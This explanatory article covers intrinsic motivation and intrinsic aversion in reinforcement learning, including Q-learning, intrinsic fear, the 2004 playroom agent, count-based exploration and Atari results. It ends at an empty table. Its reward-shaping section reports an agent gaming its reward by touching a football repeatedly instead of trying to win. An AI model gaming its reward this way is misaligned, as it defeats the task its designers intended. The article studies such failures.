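# Intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning, and how it differs from intrinsic aversion to dangerous states

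## Rewards, exploration and the idea of an intrinsic reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Designers usually tie it to a task, such as scoring points in a video game, and researchers call this extrinsic reward. With intrinsic motivation, the agent also generates reward for itself, typically for encountering something new or surprising or for getting better at something, which encourages it to explore even when the task gives no reward. Intrinsic aversion is similar, but the agent generates a penalty for itself in states that it has learned to associate with catastrophe.

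Intrinsic motivation and intrinsic aversion both change the rewards that an ordinary learning algorithm receives, so their effect on an agent depends on how that algorithm turns rewards into behaviour.

### States, policies and values

At each time step the agent observes a state, a description of its situation (such as the picture on a game screen), and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent chooses using a policy, a rule that assigns to each state an action or a probability for each possible action. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the component that computes the reward the "critic". Unlike a teacher, a critic only scores what the agent did and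 doesn't supply the right action.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is twenty steps away contributes only about 0.12. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knew Q for the best possible policy could act optimally just by taking the action with the highest Q in every state.

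### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning estimates those numbers from experience. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates, say all zeros. When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent computes a target,

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If s′ ends the episode, the target is just r. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target:

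Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (y − Q(s, a)).

The learning rate α sets how far.

Murphy (2025) works through a small example in *Reinforcement Learning*. Three cells form a column, with S1 at the top, S3 at the bottom and an exit at each end. Leaving through the bottom exit earns 1, and every other move earns 0. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α = 1, Q(S3, down) becomes 1 the first time the agent leaves through the bottom. In the next episode, the agent steps down from S2 into S3. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so Q(S2, down) rises from 0 to 0.9 (with α = 0.5 it would have risen to 0.45). An episode later, the same calculation gives Q(S1, down) = 0.81. The influence of the reward spreads backwards from the exit, one cell per episode in this run.

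Penalties spread less readily than rewards because the target takes a maximum over actions. If the top exit carried a reward of −1, Q(S1, up) would fall to −1. But the estimate for moving up from S2 into S1 would still settle at 0.9 × 0.81, about 0.73, as it does without the penalty, because the target uses only the best action in S1, which is to go back down. The agent therefore doesn't learn to avoid S1. This is harmless if it never slips, but leaves it no safety margin if it sometimes acts at random or its estimates drift.

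### Neural networks and forgetting

A table can hold the estimates for three cells, but a game screen can show far more images than any table could list. Practical systems therefore use function approximation, in which a neural network takes in the state and outputs an estimate of Q for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between estimate and target. The best-known example is the deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015, which, as Murphy recounts, outperformed humans at various Atari games.

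The DQN stores each experience (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. This lets the agent use each experience many times and avoids training batches made up of near-identical consecutive moments. The DQN also computes its targets from an older, frozen copy of the network, so that the targets don't shift with every update.

Networks have a weakness that tables lack. Changing one entry in a table leaves the others alone, whereas in a network all states share the same weights, and training on some states alters the estimates for the rest. While a state keeps turning up in the training data, further training corrects the damage. Once it stops turning up, nothing does, and the network can lose what it had learned there. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. (The "catastrophe" in the name is the loss of memory, and the lost material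 can be perfectly harmless.)

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) addresses catastrophe states, which the designer says a good policy should almost never enter. An agent that learns to avoid such a state stops collecting data about it. New experience then pushes the old accidents out of the replay buffer, the value estimates drift, and the policy can return to the same mistake. A very large negative reward doesn't solve this, because it affects training only while the buffer still holds the transitions that carry it. Keeping every transition doesn't help much either. If 50 fatal transitions sit among 10 million stored ones and the network trains on random batches of 32, only about one batch in 6,000 will contain any of them.

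Lipton and colleagues observed this pattern in two small problems, a toy game set on a hillside and the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. In both, DQNs kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they continued learning. The researchers also tried sampling those states more often during training, but this did not improve on the plain DQN, so forgetting the accident may not be the only cause. Another plausible cause is the maximum in the Q-learning target, which gives the states just before the accident high estimated values however well the network remembers the final step.

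### Why random actions seldom find a distant reward

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out whether another is better. A simple remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it picks the higher-rated action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, however far apart the two estimates are. When the estimates are stored in a table, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

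Random exploration can take a very long time to find a reward. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step offers two actions, a wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and the only reward comes at the end. An agent choosing at random gets all 20 steps right with probability 1/2²⁰, roughly one in a million, and needs an average of 2²¹ − 2, or 2,097,150, steps to reach the first reward. Each extra step in the task roughly doubles that wait. Epsilon-greedy can do far worse than random choice. If the untrained network assigns the wrong action a higher value at every step and ε is 0.1, the agent takes each correct step with probability 0.05, and twenty in a row with a probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

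The average wait depends heavily on the layout of the environment. It drops to 420 steps if a wrong action only moves the agent back one cell, as in a plain corridor. That is still 21 times the length of the direct route, because random steps largely undo one another. Murphy calls this behavior of epsilon-greedy agents "dithering".

If all its estimates start at zero, an agent learns nothing until it receives its first reward, because every target is 0 + γ × 0. Researchers call tasks in which rewards are rare sparse-reward tasks. One example is the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken earns points only by getting all the way across a busy road. In experiments by Lipton and colleagues, a DQN that explored at random scored zero over a few thousand episodes of the game.

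*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) separates undirected exploration, which relies on chance, from directed exploration, which uses what the agent has learned to steer it towards situations it knows little about. The survey lists safety among the drawbacks of undirected exploration, since a robot that acts at random will repeatedly pick unsafe actions. Intrinsic reward is one way to direct exploration.

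### What "intrinsic" means

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) traces the term to a 1950 psychology paper by Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys, which worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward. In other experiments, rats crossed electrified grids to explore unfamiliar spaces. Theories that derived all behaviour from drives such as hunger, thirst and pain had trouble explaining these results.

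*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) sets out the classic definition, in which a person is intrinsically motivated when doing something for its inherent satisfactions and extrinsically motivated when doing it for some separable outcome. A pupil who does homework out of interest is intrinsically motivated. Ryan and Deci class a pupil who does it only for fear of being punished by his parents as extrinsically motivated, because avoiding punishment is an outcome separate from the work.

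A motive can arise inside a person and still be extrinsic. The overview of *Intrinsic Motivation* on the website of self-determination theory, which Ryan and Deci founded, treats pride and shame as internal consequences that can drive extrinsic motivation. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) treat hunger similarly, because it arises inside the body but the goal of eating lies outside the activity of looking for food. By the psychologists' standard, then, "intrinsic aversion" to danger is a misnomer, because an agent that avoids a state because of what comes after it is extrinsically motivated, like the frightened pupil.

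Reinforcement learning uses the word "intrinsic" more loosely. Barto starts from the point that the same learning algorithm handles both intrinsic and extrinsic reward signals. The textbook picture puts the critic, which produces the reward signal, in the outside world. But an animal's reward signals come from its own brain, so Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in a paper also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, redrew the picture with the critic inside the organism. All rewards are then internal, including those from food, so location can't distinguish intrinsic rewards from extrinsic ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that no hard and fast computational feature distinguishes them either. They see a continuum from behaviour that serves reproductive success directly, such as eating, to behaviour that serves it very indirectly, such as play.

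Aubret and colleagues cite a stricter test from Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan. Under their test, a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever they mean, and extrinsic if it is a fixed function of the environment that doesn't depend on the agent's past experience. A bonus for novelty clearly meets the test for an intrinsic reward. A learned fear of catastrophe meets it only partly, because it changes with the agent's experience but depends on someone's judgement about what certain states mean. Researchers in the field use the term more broadly, for any reward or penalty that the agent computes from its own experience or models and adds to the extrinsic reward. This definition covers both the novelty bonus and the learned fear.

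### One formula, two signs

Aubret and colleagues describe the usual way of combining the two as a weighted sum. With the weight on the task fixed at 1, it reads:

total reward = extrinsic reward + weight × intrinsic term

The learning algorithm then uses the total as if it all came from the environment. The weight on the intrinsic term must be chosen carefully. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, getting there takes 200 steps, and each step yields an intrinsic reward of 0.5. Even with a weight of 0.1, the intrinsic rewards add up to 10 before discounting, ten times the reward for reaching the goal.

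This is an example of reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to the reward to guide or speed up learning. In Murphy's example of how shaping can go wrong, a football-playing agent earns extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Shaping does not change which policy is best if the added term equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state (and zero to the end of the episode). Over an episode, these terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which does not depend on the policy. Novelty bonuses and learned penalties generally do not have this form, and either can change which policy is best.

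Lipton and colleagues note that their method, like earlier work on intrinsic motivation, alters the reward function, but it penalises catastrophic transitions where the earlier work rewards new ones. The intrinsic term in their intrinsic fear algorithm is an estimate of the probability that catastrophe is near. It is subtracted from the reward rather than added, so the algebra is almost the same. The methods differ more in the information they need, because an agent can tell from its own records whether a state is new, whereas somebody has to specify which states count as catastrophes, even if the agent only needs to recognise them after the fact.

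Researchers distinguish two families of intrinsic motivation, which *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) credits to Oudeyer and Kaplan. Knowledge-based motivation rewards the agent for learning about its environment, and *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarizes it as being about prediction. Competence-based motivation is about control, and rewards the agent for mastering skills or reaching goals it has set itself. A learned fear of catastrophe fits neither family well, since it does not reward gains in knowledge or skill. Some curious agents combine the two families, such as the playroom agent of 2004, which drew its reward from surprise and used it to build skills.

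## Learning skills from surprise: the playroom agent of 2004

The playroom agent is a simulated agent with an eye, a hand and a room full of toys. Chentanez, Barto and Singh designed it to learn, through play, skills it could later use in tasks it had not yet been given. Most parts of the design already existed by 2004. Researchers had known for more than a decade about the idea of rewarding a program for its own surprise, and about that idea's weaknesses.

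### Curiosity before 2004

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defines curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of how the environment reacts. His first scheme, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, trained a neural network to predict what the agent would observe next and rewarded the agent in proportion to the network's error. The agent therefore sought situations that the network predicted badly. As the network learned, its errors shrank and so did the reward, and the agent turned to something else. Schmidhuber described this as getting bored.

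This scheme fails when the environment contains real randomness. No amount of practice improves the prediction of a fair coin, so an agent that earns reward for errors can collect it from coin tosses forever. The agent in the 1991 paper earns reward for improvement instead. A second network estimates how reliable the first one's predictions are, and the agent's reward is the change in that estimate. Once the estimate settles, the agent earns nothing from coin tosses. Schmidhuber tested the idea in a small world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed fixed rules. The error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random.

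Richard Sutton's simpler exploration bonus, from the same period, rewarded actions the agent had not tried for a while. Barto counts it as an early form of intrinsic reward.

Chentanez, Barto and Singh based their version on neuroscience. Dopamine cells respond to an unexpected reward with a short burst of activity. In a companion paper from the same year, *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, they point out that in monkeys this activity closely follows the error that drives many reinforcement learning algorithms, which is the gap between the target and the old estimate. The cells also respond to striking new sights and sounds, and that response fades as the stimulus becomes familiar.

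The playroom agent responds to surprise rather than novelty. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, explain that something is novel if memory holds no record of it and surprising if it contradicts an expectation. A lamp's hundredth flicker is not novel, but it can still be surprising if the agent expected the lamp to stay steady. Humans seem to use the two signals differently. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) fitted a learning model to people's choices in a task with many steps, and found that novelty drove their exploration while surprise adjusted how fast they learned. Because the playroom agent explores in pursuit of surprise, it is a doubtful model of human curiosity.

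### A critic inside the organism

Chentanez, Barto and Singh moved the critic inside the organism by splitting the environment in two. The external environment is the world outside the animal or robot. The internal environment, which contains the critic, is everything inside the animal or robot except the part that learns.

This split suggests a different way to design agents, though it changes no equations. Designers normally write a new reward function for each problem, such as 1 for winning at backgammon and 0 for losing. A critic that belongs to the organism could instead be a single motivational system that stays the same across problems. The internal environment also holds the agent's memories and predictions, so the reward can depend on what the agent already knows, as any reward for surprise must. Barto adds that the source of reward is still outside the learning part of the agent,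 so the learning part cannot fully control it.

In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek distinguish an extrinsic reward function, which serves one particular problem, from an intrinsic one, which makes it easier to learn a wide class of problems.

### From a surprise to a skill

The agent stores each skill as an option, a kind of subroutine with its own policy, a set of states in which it can start and a rule for when it ends. While following an option, the agent chooses each action according to the current state, so it can adapt when something moves. An option can also call other options.

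The designers decide beforehand which events are salient, meaning worth the agent's attention. In the playroom these are changes in light and sound. Suppose the agent happens to turn on the light for the first time. The algorithm then takes three steps:

1. It creates an option for turning on the light. The state just before the event becomes the option's first starting state, and the option ends when the light comes on.
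2. It creates a model of that option, which predicts where the option will end if the agent starts it in a given state, and how much extrinsic reward the agent will collect on the way.
3. It gives the agent an intrinsic reward for the event.

From then on, the algorithm keeps improving the option and its model as the agent moves about. Whenever an action leads into one of the option's starting states, the algorithm adds the previous state to the set of starting states, so the set spreads backwards from the light switch. One action can train many options at once, because the algorithm uses the result to update the policy of every option that would have chosen the same action, even if another option, or none, was in control.

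The intrinsic reward for a salient event is

intrinsic reward = τ × [1 − P(event)],

where τ is a constant and P(event) is the option model's predicted probability of the event, judged from the state just before it. At every other moment the intrinsic reward is zero.

The reward shrinks as the prediction improves. Suppose τ is 1, the prediction starts at 0, and each occurrence closes a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time the light comes on, then 0.8, 0.64 and about 0.51 the next three times, and about 0.11 the eleventh time. The actual model also discounts for delay, so the reward levels off at τ(1 − γ) instead of zero. With γ = 0.99, that is one hundredth of the first reward. If the light later comes on in a state where the agent has never seen this happen, the prediction for that state is still poor and the reward returns.

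The agent keeps its behaviour values separate from the values inside each option. The behaviour values determine what the agent does next, and the intrinsic reward updates only these. The agent learns an option's own values from any extrinsic reward and, as Stout, Konidaris and Barto (2005) explain for a closely related version, from a fixed reward for completing the option. This separation lets the agent stop pursuing an activity and still keep the skill. Once the light switch stops being surprising, the behaviour values for using it fall and the agent moves on to other activities, but the option for turning on the light works as well as before. If surprise also trained the options, each skill would lose its reward just as the agent mastered it.

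### The playroom experiment

The playroom is a five-by-five grid containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, two movable blocks and a toy monkey. The agent has an eye, a hand and a visual marker that it can leave on a square, and it senses which objects are under each of them. It can move the eye one square at a time, send it to a random object, or bring the eye, hand and marker together in various ways. When the eye and hand are both on an object, the agent can also use it, for instance by flicking the switch or kicking the ball, which rolls in a straight line to the marker.

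Some toys depend on others. Pressing the blue block turns music on and pressing the red one turns it off, but both look grey in the dark. The bell rings if the ball hits it. The monkey makes frightened sounds only if the bell rings while the music is playing and the room is dark.

Starting in a dark and silent room, the agent needs 14 steps to make the monkey cry out:

- **Light on (steps 1–3):** move the eye to the switch, move the hand to the eye, push the switch.
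- **Music on (steps 4–6):** find the blue block with the eye, move the hand there, press the block.
- **Light off (steps 7–9):** find the switch again, move the hand there, push it.
- **Bell (steps 10–14):** find the bell with the eye, move the marker to it, find the ball, move the hand to the ball, kick it.

Random exploration would seldom produce this sequence, but an agent that can already work the light, the music and the bell only has to put four skills in the right order.

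At first the agent explored at random and received no extrinsic reward. It soon discovered how to turn the light on and off, repeated both actions many times while the results were still surprising, and then moved on. It learned the harder skills later, with the monkey's cry among the last, but once it had the simpler skills it learned the complex ones quickly, after only a few intrinsic rewards. It kept using the light switch long after the reward for that had faded, because the switch was now a step towards the music and the monkey. This order arose without being programmed, because easy events happen by accident sooner and the agent could build harder skills from the ones it already had.

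The designers then gave an extrinsic reward for making the monkey cry out and compared two agents that started with no knowledge of this task. One learned from the extrinsic reward alone, while the other also used intrinsic reward. Over 100 repetitions, the second agent needed far fewer steps on average between cries. Chentanez, Barto and Singh concluded that skills learned through intrinsic reward make a wide variety of later tasks easier, although they illustrated this with only one task.

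### How much the surprise contributed

The second agent in that comparison had both a reward for surprise and a growing collection of skills, so the experiment could not show which of them mattered. Barto and Şimşek separated the two by comparing three agents on the monkey task. The first used only basic actions. The second also built skills, trained by rewards that did not affect its choice of what to do. The third built skills and also received the reward for surprise.

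The skills helped greatly, but adding the reward for surprise did not improve learning further, and giving it a large weight slowed learning. Barto and Şimşek found the same pattern in a simpler playroom where turning on the music was the only salient event. Over 50 repetitions, the reward for surprise helped only slightly at best, and performance fell as they raised its weight, τ, from 1 to 5 to 10. The skills therefore seem to have contributed much more to the 2004 agent's success than the reward for surprise did.

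They traced the problem to two faults in the intrinsic reward. It did not spread well to states further from the salient event, so it gave the agent little guidance on how to get there. It also influenced behaviour for too long, because the agent kept assigning a high value to an action after the reward for it had disappeared. Value estimates change gradually. If an estimate starts at 1 and every later target is 0, a learning rate of 0.1 takes 22 updates to bring it below 0.1, and the agent may spend all of them repeating something it can already do.

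Barto and Şimşek also tried rewarding improvement, much as Schmidhuber had. The reward was the change in each option model's predicted chance of reaching its goal, summed over all options and their starting states. It helped early in training but later distracted the agent, which kept earning reward for small changes in its models when it could have been working on the monkey.

They defend intrinsic reward by arguing that speed on a single task is the wrong test. An agent that plays will be slower at its current task, and the benefit should appear over the many tasks it meets later. The argument is reasonable, but neither the 2004 experiment nor the follow-up measured performance over many tasks.

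### Hand-picked events and a harmless room

The agent chose when to practise each skill, but its designers chose which events it could learn to bring about. With different events, the same algorithm would have learned different skills or none. Chentanez, Barto and Singh called surprise at salient events one of the simplest possible forms of intrinsic reward, and acknowledged that it cannot explain what makes many kinds of exploration interesting.

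The formula also has the weakness of Schmidhuber's first scheme. If the bell rang after only half of the kicks, the prediction would settle near 0.5, and the agent would keep receiving a reward of about half of τ for each ring, however long it practised. Stout, Konidaris and Barto call this a shortcoming and suggest rewarding events that are neither fully predictable nor impossible to predict.

The algorithm also ran in a second simulated world, modelled on a test area for Sony's Aibo robot dogs. The robot started in a dark room, where a glowing panel turned on the light and revealed a second panel that opened a door. The door led to a charger, which rang a bell and gave an extrinsic reward. Every step carried a small penalty. The robot could turn the light on and off consistently after about 2,500 steps, and learned to open the door and ring the bell after about 12,500. By the end of the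 run, at 25,000 steps, it had also learned that switching off the light and closing the door were not worth the effort.

Opening the door in that world sets off an alarm. The algorithm treats an alarm like any other change in sound, so the robot earned intrinsic reward for triggering it. The playroom agent likewise earned reward for frightening the monkey. This was harmless because nothing in either world could injure or kill the agent. But the formula has no term for whether an event is good or bad, so an unpredicted explosion would earn the same reward as an unpredicted light.

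In their companion paper, Barto and his co-authors proposed that an agent should find it unpleasant to explore regions it is not yet ready to learn about. The idea goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who held that moderate novelty is the most pleasant and that extreme novelty repels. The playroom agent did not include this aversion. Even if it had, an aversion to confusion would not have reliably kept it away from danger, because a dangerous place can be easy to understand.

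### Learning to control instead of learning to predict

Although the agent's reward came from prediction errors, its designers cared about competence. They took the term "competence" from the psychologist Robert White, who argued in 1959 that play and exploration serve an animal's need to deal effectively with its surroundings. Barto contrasts this view with Schmidhuber's, in which intrinsic motivation exists to improve a model of the world. In Barto's opinion, prediction is useful only because it helps with control. We can't control the weather, but we can use a forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. He notes that Schmidhuber would instead treat control as a by-product of the search for better predictions, and leaves the question open.

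A competence-based reward can measure skill directly. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* describes models that estimate the agent's probability of reaching a goal. Some generate high motivation when that probability is low, and others when it is rising. The second kind keeps the agent from spending effort on goals it never gets better at reaching.

By the end of the 2010s, researchers had also found ways to do without a fixed list of salient events. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe agents that use one network for all goals. The network takes in the current state and a goal, so in principle any state can serve as a goal, and what the agent learns about one goal can help it with similar ones. Hindsight experience replay lets an agent learn more from each attempt. If the agent aimed for one place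 and ended up in another, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time, with the place the agent reached as the goal, and learns from it as a success.

With so many possible goals, the agent has to decide what to practise first. Aubret and colleagues give the example of a robot that should learn to grasp an object before learning to put it in a box. They describe this as another exploration problem, in which the agent explores skills instead of states. The playroom agent solved a small version of this problem almost by accident, because its toys formed a progression from easy to hard.

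### Which rewards would evolution choose?

Barto and Şimşek judged the reward for surprise by an outside measure, the number of times the monkey cried out. Singh and colleagues built a general theory on the same separation in 2010. An agent learns from its reward, but somebody else, or natural selection, may judge its life by a different score, which they call fitness. They define the optimal reward function as

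r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the history of the agent's whole life when it learns from r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and the average E runs over a range of environments. One candidate for r simply pays out fitness as reward. The optimal function can never do worse than that candidate, and it can do better if the agent has a short life or an incomplete view of its world.

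In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box held food, but the agent had to eat on the step right after opening it, before the food escaped. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version, however, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so it could not raise its fitness during that half. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a high reward for having just eaten, but it also made opening a box more rewarding than other moments of hunger. Agents with this reward function played with the boxes while they were empty and were ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, at the expense of eating.

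In the second experiment, a bird hunted for worms at the ends of three corridors on a three-by-three grid. After the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird could see it only from the worm's own square. Singh and colleagues searched for the best mix of two rewards, one for eating and one for taking actions that the bird had not taken recently. The second reward, which was much like Sutton's exploration bonus, got more weight in the best mix. Birds rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because their model of the world kept predicting worms where they had found them before. They ate less than a bird that moved at random, and several orders of magnitude less than birds with the best mix.

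The playroom agent's intrinsic reward is supposed to fade, whereas the bird's bonus must last all its life. Barto and Şimşek recommend temporary intrinsic rewards so that the agent eventually returns to its extrinsic task. A temporary reward suits learning about a light switch, which works the same way every time, but the bird has to search for food again after every meal. How long an intrinsic reward should last therefore depends on whether the agent's ignorance is temporary. Singh and colleagues needed a lasting change in the bird's behavior, so reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged would not have worked.

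Their theory also allows for inborn aversions. They mention that events early in an agent's life could harm it physically and so lower its fitness, and a search for the best reward function might then favour a built-in penalty for going near the source of that harm. They did not test this, and hunger was the worst thing that could happen to an agent in either experiment.

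## Bonuses for rarely visited states

The foraging bird in Singh and colleagues' second experiment ate more when it also earned reward for actions it had not taken recently. A count-based bonus works in a similar way, but it depends on how often the agent has tried something instead of how long ago. The agent counts the number of times n(s, a) that it has taken action a in state s, and adds to its reward

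exploration bonus = β / √n(s, a),

where β is a weight that the designer chooses. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

### Optimism under uncertainty

The bonus contains a square root because an average of n independent measurements typically misses the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The bonus is therefore roughly as large as the error that may remain in the agent's estimate, and adding it moves the estimate towards the top of the range that the evidence allows. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

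Suppose one slot machine has paid 0.6 on average over 100 plays, and another has paid 0.5 over four plays. With β = 1, the agent values the first at 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and the second at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so it plays the second. If the second machine's true average is 0.5, its optimistic value falls to 0.7 by the 25th play, and the agent soon returns to the first. If the second pays more than the first, the agent stays with it. The agent corrects an overestimate by playing the machine, but it may never correct an underestimate because it may not play that machine again.

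Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied the idea to problems with many states. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB, records the average reward R̂ for each action in each state and the frequency T̂ with which each next state followed. It then solves

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β / √n(s, a),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q and never acts at random. Because the bonus is part of the equation for Q, it spreads backwards like any other reward. A familiar state gets a high value if it leads to an unfamiliar one, so the agent can plan a route of many steps to a place it barely knows.

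One of their test problems, RiverSwim, has six states in a row. Swimming left always works, and doing so at the left end gives a reward of 5. Swimming right, against the current, usually leaves the agent where it is, but the right end gives a reward of 10,000. Strehl and Littman had earlier found that an epsilon-greedy agent was slow to learn this problem. MBIE-EB found the large reward and exploited it within a test of 5,000 steps.

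### What the guarantee covers

Strehl and Littman counted a step as a mistake if the agent's policy at that step was worse than the best possible one by more than a chosen tolerance, ε. They proved that in any problem with finitely many states and actions, the number of mistakes MBIE-EB makes stays, with high probability, below a bound that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The waiting time of a random explorer can grow much faster.

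The proof relies on optimism, meaning that the agent's estimates almost never fall below the true values. A plan can therefore fall well short of its estimate only if it has a fair chance of soon reaching actions that the agent has rarely tried. Each try raises an action's count until the action is well known, so plans can fall well short only a limited number of times.

The bound itself is very loose. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

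(number of states)² × (number of actions) / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁶).

For a problem the size of RiverSwim, with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, this comes to more than four trillion steps.

The guarantee also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, because an agent may take a very long time to reach some part of its world and will have to learn about it then. More seriously for safety, the guarantee offers no protection against irreversible harm, because near-optimality is defined relative to the agent's current state. If the agent falls into a pit with no way out, a policy that does nearly as well as possible inside the pit counts as near-optimal from then on.

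How fast the bonus shrinks also matters. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proposed a bonus proportional to 1/n in 2009, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that an agent using it learned a small benchmark problem faster than an algorithm with a guarantee like Strehl and Littman's. But Kolter and Ng also proved that no bonus shrinking faster than 1/√n can give such a guarantee. After 100 visits, a 1/n bonus is down to 0.01, while the error in the average may still be near 0.1, so a good action that had bad luck early on can stay underrated.

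### Counting images that never repeat

Counting visits works for six states but fails for a video game. Even an Atari screen shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of grey has about 10¹⁵⁹³ possible images. Nearly every image the agent sees is new and therefore earns the same bonus, so the agent learns nothing from the bonus about where to go.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaced the count with a pseudo-count derived from a density model. A density model assigns each image a probability based on the images it has seen so far. The one in this paper estimates the probability of each pixel's shade from a few neighbouring pixels and multiplies these probabilities together. An image the agent has never seen can therefore receive a fairly high probability if it resembles earlier ones.

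The probability alone doesn't reveal how familiar an image is, since in a varied game even familiar images have tiny probabilities. Bellemare and colleagues look instead at how much the probability rises when the model trains on the image once more. Call the probability before this ρ and the probability after it ρ′. If the model were keeping ordinary counts, with N visits to this image out of n in total, then

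ρ = N / n and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1).

The first equation gives n = N / ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the probability that the density model assigns to an image rises from 0.02 to 0.03 after the model is updated on that image once. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, as if the agent had seen the image about twice in 97 observations. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model has little left to learn about that image. When the density model is just a table of observed frequencies, the formula gives the true count.

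In their main experiments, the bonus was 0.05 / √(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. The bonus is about 0.036 when N is 1.94 and about 0.0036 when N is 196. The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite, at 0.5, when N is zero.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on the road-crossing game Freeway. They had the game's chicken alternate between standing still for 250,000 frames and walking up the screen for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings. It also rose a little while the chicken stood still, because the screens in the two situations look much alike. A pseudo-count can therefore rise slightly for a state the agent hasn't revisited.

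The choice of density model determines which states count as similar. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) used a neural network as the density model and described what the theory requires of it. One requirement is that the model learn more slowly as training goes on, just as each new data point changes an average less. Amin and colleagues describe a variant that computes the pseudo-count from features of a state instead of the raw image.

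### Montezuma's Revenge in 2016

Montezuma's Revenge was perhaps the hardest Atari game for learning agents at the time. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. Most published agents scored close to zero.

Bellemare and colleagues trained two DQN agents on Montezuma's Revenge, one with the bonus and one without. After 50 million frames, the agent without the bonus had visited two of the 24 rooms in the first level, and the agent with it had visited 15. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, more than any earlier agent. One run consistently reached 6,600.

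Besides adding the bonus to the DQN, Bellemare and colleagues mixed the usual learning target with the return the agent had actually received, so that a distant reward affected the value estimates of earlier states more quickly. Without this change, the agent with the bonus still explored much more than the agent without it, but its network couldn't keep its value estimates accurate and its performance soon fell.

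They also gave the bonus to a different learning algorithm, A3C. In the standard version of the game, where the console sometimes repeats the previous action, this agent averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames. When each lost life ended the training episode, it averaged only 142, possibly because death then cut off all future reward and made risky exploration less attractive. In a version without the random repeats, however, the reported average was the same either way.

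### Tests across the Atari suite

Scores on Montezuma's Revenge kept rising, and by 2019 one agent had passed 400,000 points. But successive agents differed in their networks, learning algorithms and amount of training as well as in how they explored. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) used a single learner, an improved DQN called Rainbow, and changed only its exploration method. The methods included epsilon-greedy, pseudo-counts and random network distillation, a bonus based on a network's prediction error.

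These are the average scores after 200 million frames on the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore, with sparse rewards:

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Pseudo-counts | Random network distillation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
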